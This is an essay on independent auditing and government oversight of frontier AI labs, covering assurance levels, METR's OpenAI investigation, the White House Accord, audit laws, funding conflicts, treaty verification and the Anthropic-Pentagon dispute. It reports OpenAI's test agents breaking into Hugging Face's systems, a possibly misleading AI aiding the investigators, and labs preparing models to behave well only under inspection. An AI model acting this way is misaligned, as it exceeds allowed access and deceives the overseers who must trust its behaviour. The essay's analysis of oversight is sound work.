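An overseer that sees only what the company hands over also can't tell what is missing. In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that treated prominent users differently. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so the board's funding was fairly secure, but it still lacked facts the company had. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a board member to assess what effective AI oversight would require.

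The right to publish determines who can act on the findings. If only the lab's managers see a damning report, the public, legislators and customers can't respond to it. Some details must stay secret, such as an unrepaired weakness that criminals could use, so it matters a great deal whether the lab or someone else decides what to remove. If nobody has to respond to a bad finding, a lab may find it cheaper to accept criticism than to change. Good access also helps, because a regulator that detects most breaches can deter them with smaller penalties.

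On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation organisations set out conditions for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had recently spoken in favour of the idea. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a lab's own senior risk assessors, to speak to staff privately and to report directly to the board. They would let a lab redact findings only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. They would also rule out evaluators that a lab owns, that do other significant business with it, or whose pay depends on what they find.

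The signatories ask for a lot in the letter, but they don't ask for someone other than the lab to choose the evaluator. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings removes only the crudest pressure, because the evaluator may still want next year's contract. The signatories do ask for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, which would help. Several of them run organisations that could do this work but might not get it if evaluators were chosen at random.

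### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which he wrote with several dozen co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to define how much trust an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors mainly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they see more nonpublic information, take less on trust and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-3 auditors would take even less on trust. At AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. They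 would therefore catch a lab that prepared a model to behave unusually well for the inspection, much as Volkswagen programmed its engines to run cleaner during emissions tests. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

The scale is useful because people use the word "audit" for anything from a week of testing to a search through a company's internal records. It could also stop a lab from presenting a narrow check as general approval. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold, since a lab may change a model within days of the audit.

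An auditor can examine a company thoroughly and still depend on it for work. A lab could hire a friendly firm for an AAL-2 audit, and the firm might find a serious problem but play it down. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat independence separately from thoroughness. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that the US Congress created for this purpose in 2002, after Enron. Many of the co-authors work at organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they know the subject well and would also gain from a rule requiring more audits.

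### How current arrangements compare

Labs already let some outsiders in, and several have promised to admit more. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Why the lab takes part | Strongest point | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI invited the investigators | METR took no fee | OpenAI's own conduct was out of scope |
| AVERI's test of a Gemini model | Google agreed to it | Each side kept its secrets | It covers a model, not a company |
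| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | A board committee follows up problems | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legal duty from 2028 | A lab can't decline | A compulsory audit can still be lenient |
| EU Code of Practice | Helps show compliance with EU law | Outside evaluation is the normal rule | The company appoints the evaluators |

### METR at OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises. Two were from METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who was working under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms they worked under in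 enough detail for readers to judge how independent they were.

The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six resembled questions METR had already published as suitable for such an investigation, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI also set the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July.

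The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs had worked. Three capable people therefore spent six days studying the agents' behaviour, with no mandate to judge the company's. The short visit was a fair practical reason to keep the scope narrow, but someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI would most want answers to the questions left out.

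The investigators had better access than outsiders usually get. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they spoke to nine of its researchers at some length. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They checked what they received by tracing a random sample of the agents' messages back to the transcripts, and concluded that they had the great majority of the relevant activity. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either. They relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to get through so much material, although it had also taken part in the incident. They warned that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

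OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. That is a much broader right than the evaluators' open letter would allow. The investigators limited the damage by stating at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This tells readers whether the investigators considered the removals important, though not what was removed. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators changed some passages in response.

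On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, this was roughly an AAL-1 exercise with some of the access expected at AAL-2. The public learned a great deal from it that they would otherwise have had to take OpenAI's word for. The published terms did not oblige the company to act on the findings.

### A test with secrets on both sides

Another obstacle is that both sides in an evaluation have secrets to protect. If a lab sees the questions in advance, it can train its model to answer them, and the score then means little. If evaluators get access to the model's internals, they might leak technology worth billions of dollars. When AVERI tested one of Google's Gemini models, they arranged the test with Google so that neither side saw the other's secrets.

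A method that keeps evaluators from copying anything takes away one of the best excuses a lab has for refusing outsiders. It also makes the choice of evaluator less sensitive, because the lab has less to fear from a stranger. If the method becomes cheap, a regulator could send the same confidential test to every lab and compare the results.

A test of this kind still covers only how a model responds to a particular set of questions. It can't show whether managers overruled a safety team or what a stronger model is doing inside the company. Someone also has to confirm that the tested model is the one customers will use. While the questions stay secret, other scientists can't easily judge their quality. The method suits the part of an audit that measures a model's behavior, but people who can read the company's records have to study the company itself.

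### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

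The accord at first had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have now agreed that by 31 December they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. They have set no deadline for an auditor to finish.

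A company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could use that month to argue for strict standards. It could also help write them, but then it would be assessing work it had contributed to. In either case the standards are the company's own, so an auditor can truthfully report that the company's controls meet them even when both the controls and the standards are poor.

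The board committee is the most useful part of the design, because it gives an auditor someone to report to besides the managers who ordered the work. How much that helps depends on who elects the board. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so even a director with no other tie to the company depends on him for her seat. OpenAI raises a similar doubt, because its directors overlap with the foundation that appoints them. Anthropic's committee has a better claim to independence, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors.

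The accord is not legally binding. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted, however, that it might eventually make sense to make the measures law.

The accord has also created customers for audit firms. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the deal has a giant loophole and asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her company would benefit if the answer were an accreditation scheme, as Fortune's author note makes clear. The question is still a good one, because a company under a deadline, with no official list of qualified firms, can hire almost anyone and say that it has kept its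 promise.

### Audits required by law

Under California's SB 53, a lab could comply by explaining that it makes little use of outside assessors. Illinois SB 315 closes that gap for every lab it covers by requiring audits from 2028.

Gujarat shows the risk of relying on the duty alone. The law there also required plants to submit audits, and it provided for certified auditors and severe penalties, but the auditors filed false readings anyway. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it hardly reviewed them. The law had created a market in which the cheapest and most agreeable auditor did best. Illinois may get the same kind of market if labs can choose freely among auditors who want to be hired again. The state could use the time before 2028 to accredit auditors, decide how labs and auditors will be matched, and arrange for a second team to repeat part of the work.

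Companies already make a more specific promise under the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its most capable models, in addition to its own tests. It may skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort, such as keeping a public call open for 20 working days. In the second case, it should allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

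That exception is sensible while good evaluators are scarce, because without it a shortage of them could block releases. But it also gives a company in a hurry a reason to make its requirements hard to meet. The company appoints the evaluators, so if it would rather not have any, it can set a high bar for expertise and security and wait 20 days. Meta declined to sign the code. Under the Act, the Commission can also appoint its own experts to examine a model, which takes the choice away from the company.

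### Free credits and the fear of losing access

METR's policy is not to take payment from a lab for an assessment like the one at OpenAI, but it does allow free credits for running the lab's models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days. Credits are much less of a temptation than a fee because they can't be spent like money, but they still make the evaluator dependent on the lab. The investigators say they could not have covered so much material in the time without AI, and OpenAI also had to raise the limits on how fast they could use it. A lab could therefore make an investigation shallower by giving fewer credits or keeping those limits low.

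Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that METR needs good working relationships with companies, and that they were aware "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their judgments as they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that they hid a serious finding.

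The footnote is still some of the best evidence on this question, because METR had refused payment and so removed the motive that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat. But a harsh report could still lose METR its access and make labs more reluctant to admit anyone else. For an organisation that cares about safety, avoiding this may be a stronger motive than money. Refusing payment can't solve this problem, but if a law gave evaluators a right of entry, a harsh report would no longer put their future access at risk.

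### Gifts from people who own part of a lab

An evaluator or critic that refuses money from labs needs other funders, but much of the money for AI safety comes from people who grew rich in technology, and some of them own part of a lab. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round. He is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, which is one of the largest donors to AI safety work and supports AVERI.

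Max Tegmark signed the statement against Anthropic despite these ties. A donor may also back strict oversight because he knows the company well. Brundage told Fortune in January 2026 that AVERI had received gifts from current and former employees of frontier labs, but not from executives. He took these gifts as a sign that people in the industry want more accountability.

The sums are about to become much larger. Olah's pledge to give away most of his stake would alone be worth about $6 billion, based on his wealth as reported in May. Fortune reported that AVERI was seeking $13 million for two years of work, so his gift could fund several hundred such institutes for that long. Anthropic has also matched donations of shares by its early employees, which means many more people have Anthropic money to give away. If even a small part goes to AI safety, most of the field's evaluators and critics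 could soon depend on the fortunes of one of the companies they assess.

A donor can influence a charity without asking for anything in return. The director of a small charity will know where its money comes from when she decides whether to call Anthropic reckless. If the donor still holds Anthropic shares, a report that lowers their price also reduces what the donor can give next year. Donors could reduce this problem by selling their shares first and giving the money to a fund whose managers they cannot direct or replace. Charities could also publish every large gift from someone with a stake in a lab. Neither step would stop people from feeling grateful, but publishing the gifts would let outsiders take the connection into account.

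### When evaluators change jobs

People as well as money move between these organisations. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Steven Adler and Daniel Kokotajlo also left OpenAI, and Adler later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* while Kokotajlo signed the open letter on embedding evaluators. Holden Karnofsky moved in the other direction, joining Anthropic after he helped found Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

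Evaluators who have worked at a lab know where to look and which explanations to doubt, but they may also have friends there, own shares in it, or hold an old grudge. An evaluator who hopes to join a lab has a subtler conflict of interest, because labs pay far more than charities do and her report may be the first thing a future manager reads. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors did become more honest when their incentives changed, but they visited each plant for only about three days a year, whereas an evaluator embedded at a lab for months would have more time to make friends there.

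Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods both for people who move from labs to evaluators and for those who move the other way. American law already makes an accountant who has audited a public company wait a year before taking a senior finance job there. In AI, a long wait before former lab researchers could become evaluators would waste scarce expertise, because few people are qualified in the first place and a researcher who has been away for two years may no longer understand how the newest models work. The public would lose less of that expertise if these researchers were barred only from assessing their former employer and had to sell any shares in it. It would lose even less from a ban on joining a lab soon after assessing it, since the evaluator could keep evaluating in the meantime.

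### Paying without choosing

Brundage has proposed a compromise in which companies may pay for their audits but may not choose the auditor. Taxpayers would then not have to pay to examine some of the richest companies in the world, and evaluators would not have to rely on donors who own shares in those companies.

American nuclear and bank regulators have both relied on fees from the companies they oversee, and the main difference was whether those companies could switch regulators. Fees from the companies that run nuclear reactors pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work. Those companies can't switch regulators, and they were already paying fees when the commission shut down Peach Bottom in 1987. Before the financial crisis, a bank could change its supervisor by changing its type of charter. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision,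 which depended on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office.

A public body could keep a list of accredited AI evaluators, set their fee, and assign one to each lab at random. It would also have to set a minimum scope for the audits, because a lab that can't choose its auditor might still limit what the auditor may ask. It would then have to send a second team to repeat part of the work, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Brundage's rule covers only two of the six conditions, and a lab could use any of the other four to make an independent auditor ineffective.

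Anthropic took a small step in this direction when it let its trustees approve outside reviewers, which is better than leaving the choice to managers who own shares. But the trustees are still part of the company's structure. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. If Anthropic wanted to address that doubt before any law required it to, it could let an outside body pick the evaluators, agree in advance to publish all their findings after a short security review, and give up the right to dismiss them.

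## Whether oversight can last while states compete over AI

A public body that assigned evaluators to labs would get its powers from a government, and the governments with the most power over frontier labs want those labs to win. The United States buys AI for its military and intelligence agencies, limits which chips China can buy, and treats the success of its leading labs as a national advantage. Sceptics expect such a government to stop overseeing its labs once oversight threatens its lead. Some conclude that it shouldn't attempt oversight, and others that it must first reach an agreement with its rival.

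### Why a country might refuse to slow down

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan describes a race for global dominance and predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The administration told federal agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding where to spend AI money. It also asked CAISI, the federal testing body, to check frontier models for national security risks, so even then it did not oppose all oversight.

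People who fear AI can accept this policy as readily as enthusiasts can. If advanced AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, it matters a great deal which country gets it first. American labs answer to some extent to courts, reporters and voters, while Chinese labs ultimately answer to the Communist Party. A rule that delays only American labs would not prevent anyone from building a dangerous system and might only change who builds it, just as penalizing one of two competing labs helps the other win. A country that has fallen behind also has less to offer in negotiations over common limits.

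Lawfare reports that in May 2026, when President Trump was about to sign an order on reviewing new AI models, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, warned him that a voluntary review could become licensing in all but name, slow American companies and hand China the lead. In June, Sacks said on television that America could lose the race if it set up an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026) quotes him as putting America's lead at only six to nine months.

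If every new model waited 30 days for government review while the lab's researchers carried on with the next one, each release would come a month later. The lead, which Sacks estimates at six to nine months, would shrink to about five to eight and stay there. The delays would add up only if the reviews also interrupted research. A lab that lost a month of research four times a year would lose a six-month lead in 18 months. Sacks's argument is therefore weak against a short check before release, though much stronger against a long halt by one country alone.

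### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a halt agree that one country can't achieve much by itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute, estimates that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that stops work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until scientists know how to build it safely.

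If countries avoid caution because a rival could get ahead, an agreement that binds the rival removes that reason. Miotti (2026) adds in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If both governments believed this, neither would want to win the race, and each would mainly need to know that the other had stopped. But a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated will see the treaty as a trick to take away his country's lead. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The two sides of this argument disagree more about how dangerous the technology is than about China.

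Team Human, a campaign led by makers of online videos, is trying to change what governments believe by showing them that voters care. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported its launch in October (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In its statement, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the campaign calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". It wants governments to track AI chips as they track nuclear material, and it wants a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

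The video makers say they have more than 300 million subscribers between them, including 83 million for the engineer Mark Rober. But many people subscribe to several of these channels, and subscribers don't necessarily support a treaty. Team Human also notes that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the government to make a slowdown possible. The Center plans to deliver the signatures to elected lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, but the campaign has no comparable way to put pressure on Beijing.

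### How states could check on each other

Each side would suspect the other of cheating, so Scher and colleagues base their treaty on specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, and only a few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would first look for existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. The coalition would then track every new chip from the factory. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.

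The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. California's SB 53 starts to apply at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the proposed limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally train it again, though people could still use it.

Under the 16-chip limit, someone hiding a small cluster could easily evade the approval rule, but breaking the ban would take years. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format, and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 of them would manage about 8 × 10¹⁵. By this rough calculation, they would reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in two weeks but need about four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

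Counting chips is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴, about a hundredth as many, in a little over four years. A lab could then build it without breaking the ban. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, and have governments interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect violations. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

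This is the hardest part of the proposal to accept, and they say they are "not excited" about it. A government that can question scientists about their ideas can misuse that power, and an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. They also admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. They answer that a private company in sole control of superintelligence would be a worse threat to freedom. This will persuade only people who think somebody is likely to build superintelligence soon.

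The IAEA is also a less encouraging model than Team Human suggests. It mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, let it inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI treaty would have to open the most powerful states to inspection first. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. Scher and colleagues also want the United States and China to be able to verify compliance for themselves.

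They would start with smaller steps, such as transparency and confidence-building measures. A treaty under which each country tested its own labs' models and shared the results would be much easier to negotiate than a ban, but it would not stop the race.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Military buyers can press a lab to remove safeguards as well as add them, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had cleared Anthropic for secret work after 18 months of vetting. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, most of which is undisputed.

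In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for warfare without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them.

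On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Hegseth told him that if Anthropic did not agree by the evening of 27 February to provide Claude without the restrictions, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not agree "in good conscience".

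On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under a power that Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. The next day a senior Pentagon official was still emailing Amodei about the contract, writing that "we are very close here".

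Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, former military officers and 149 former judges. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin first ruled for the company in March, and in August she gave final judgment that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government's remaining complaint was that it could not trust Anthropic.

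The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view. In April it refused to suspend the designation, reasoning that it was weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war (*Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, Washington Examiner, 2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic can't alter a model once the military has it, but it could train the next one differently. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but a test can miss a hidden flaw.

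On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans covering federal agencies and contractors. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The loss did not ruin the company, which held a record share sale in November.

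The Pentagon had a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier of vital technology reserving control over lawful military uses. Elected governments, not executives in San Francisco, should decide how a democracy fights, and anyone who worries about a few companies choosing AI's values should take that argument seriously. But as Lin pointed out, the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. It went much further and tried to cut Anthropic off from companies whose dealings with it had nothing to do with defence. Labs will take that into account when deciding whether to refuse a government's request.

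### How the same administration came to review models

Five weeks after the blacklisting, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about Mythos's ability to find security flaws. By 17 April, Amodei was discussing cooperation at the White House. According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA started using Mythos at about that time.

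The Trump administration repealed President Biden's AI safety order on its first day, and Vice President JD Vance said that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. The White House was also preparing guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and use the company's latest models.

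Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, but the White House called it off about three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already flying to Washington. Sacks had phoned the president that morning. He had earlier indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing, according to Fortune (2026). Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead".

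Trump signed a similar order on 2 June without a ceremony. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that it lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release if the developer agrees, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence, but Just Security argues that it builds much of what a compulsory system would need, including an official test of whether a model poses a cybersecurity danger. The NSA director decides which models qualify, and the method may be secret. Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use this discretion against companies they were quarrelling with, such as Anthropic.

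On 4 August the White House presented the detailed framework to the leading companies, which accepted it. The public has not seen it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its reported contents. The framework covers advanced models that could threaten national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. During a review, the lab's own employees would have limited access to the model. This could reduce the danger from internal use, but it could also slow research.

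Sacks's prediction was partly right. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, calling the framework a "de facto licensing regime" devised behind closed doors. A lab that wants government contracts or fears another ban may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. In September, the White House Accord added voluntary promises about auditors.

### When rivalry strengthens oversight

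Fear of China led to a shorter review period in May, but a review was being considered at all because of concern about cyberattacks. A government competing with other states has a strong reason to inspect models that could break into its banks and power stations, and to learn what its own labs can do before foreign spies find out. Rivalry can therefore strengthen oversight of dangers to the state. It does much less to protect people who are harmed by chatbots or lose their jobs, and it weakens any check that would hold back the whole industry for long.

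Competition between states also affects who carries out the oversight. The NSA knows a great deal about cybersecurity and does not sell AI, so it faces no commercial pressure. But it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so a model that finds unknown flaws would be useful to it. An agency that wants to use a dangerous ability may be a poor judge of whether a lab should have created it. Secrecy makes this harder to correct, because outside critics can't object to a standard they haven't read. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned".

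### What China requires of its own developers

China already has much of the pre-release approval that Sacks fears. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Under a national standard for testing these services that took effect in November 2025, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

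These rules mostly concern what a chatbot tells the Chinese public. They require it to uphold "core socialist values" and also cover discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets. They exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a lab can train a powerful model and use it internally without this approval. An official but non-binding safety framework from September 2025 discusses the danger that people could lose control of AI. The Cyberspace Administration is not independent either, because it answers to the Communist Party, which wants Chinese companies to win.

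Even so, Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier while working under these rules. Sacks estimates the gap at six to nine months, and Scher and colleagues put it at six, although they draw opposite conclusions. Nolan writes that open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI keep coming "uncomfortably close" to the best American ones. Approval before release evidently doesn't stop a country from competing. A rule that restricted training might, but China has not tried one, so its experience provides little evidence about the effect.

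### Scientists and the nuclear test bans

People outside government have influenced rival states before, most clearly over nuclear weapons tests. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. Scientists then measured fallout in milk and children's teeth, and in 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

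The Cuban missile crisis had helped the campaigners by frightening both leaders the year before. The treaty removed the fallout that had upset the public, but it did not end the arms race. Testing could continue underground, where roughly three quarters of all nuclear tests took place. A campaign about AI could have similarly limited success, winning protection from visible harms such as chatbots that endanger children while labs continued to race in private.

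*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, is about the scientists and doctors who worked together across the Cold War divide. Many of them met at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. At the 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could watch for underground nuclear tests with few foreign inspectors. The Soviet government took up the idea but would accept only three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted at least seven. Underground tests stayed legal largely because the two governments could not agree on how to verify a ban.

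The scientists had more success two decades later. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused and said that nobody could verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor each country's test site. By July, American seismologists were setting up instruments near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, in an area that American officials had assumed the Soviet military would never open.

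Evangelista argues that such contacts helped persuade Gorbachev to stop testing, and to extend the halt against the wishes of his generals. Others give more credit to Soviet economic trouble or to Reagan's military spending. Those pressures could explain why Gorbachev wanted an agreement, but they explain less well why he stopped alone for 18 months while America kept testing. Evangelista also found that outsiders had difficulty gaining access to the Soviet system, but policy could change fast once a leader listened. American scientists could lobby openly but had to win over many more people.

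The Soviet Union ended its halt in February 1987 because the United States had kept testing. Outsiders had moderated the rivalry while it lasted, but lasting American restraint came only in 1992, when Congress suspended tests after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. This history is encouraging for people who want to influence China and the United States, but it suggests that they may have to wait for better relations.

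AI campaigners lack some of the scientists' advantages. Seismologists can detect a large explosion from another continent, while a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. Many of the people who understand frontier AI best work for the labs and own shares in them. But American and Chinese academics meet, including at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. Leo XIV can ask the world to "disarm" AI, but an AI treaty would need a way for governments to check whether a rival had kept its word, like the one the seismologists provided. Helping to develop one may be the academics' most useful contribution.

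### Bodies without a lab to protect

The United Nations now has a scientific body of this kind. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may come from the same country. They summarise the evidence on AI's benefits and risks once a year, without telling governments what to do. The panel does not cover military uses, and it cannot enter a lab, demand a document or delay a model.

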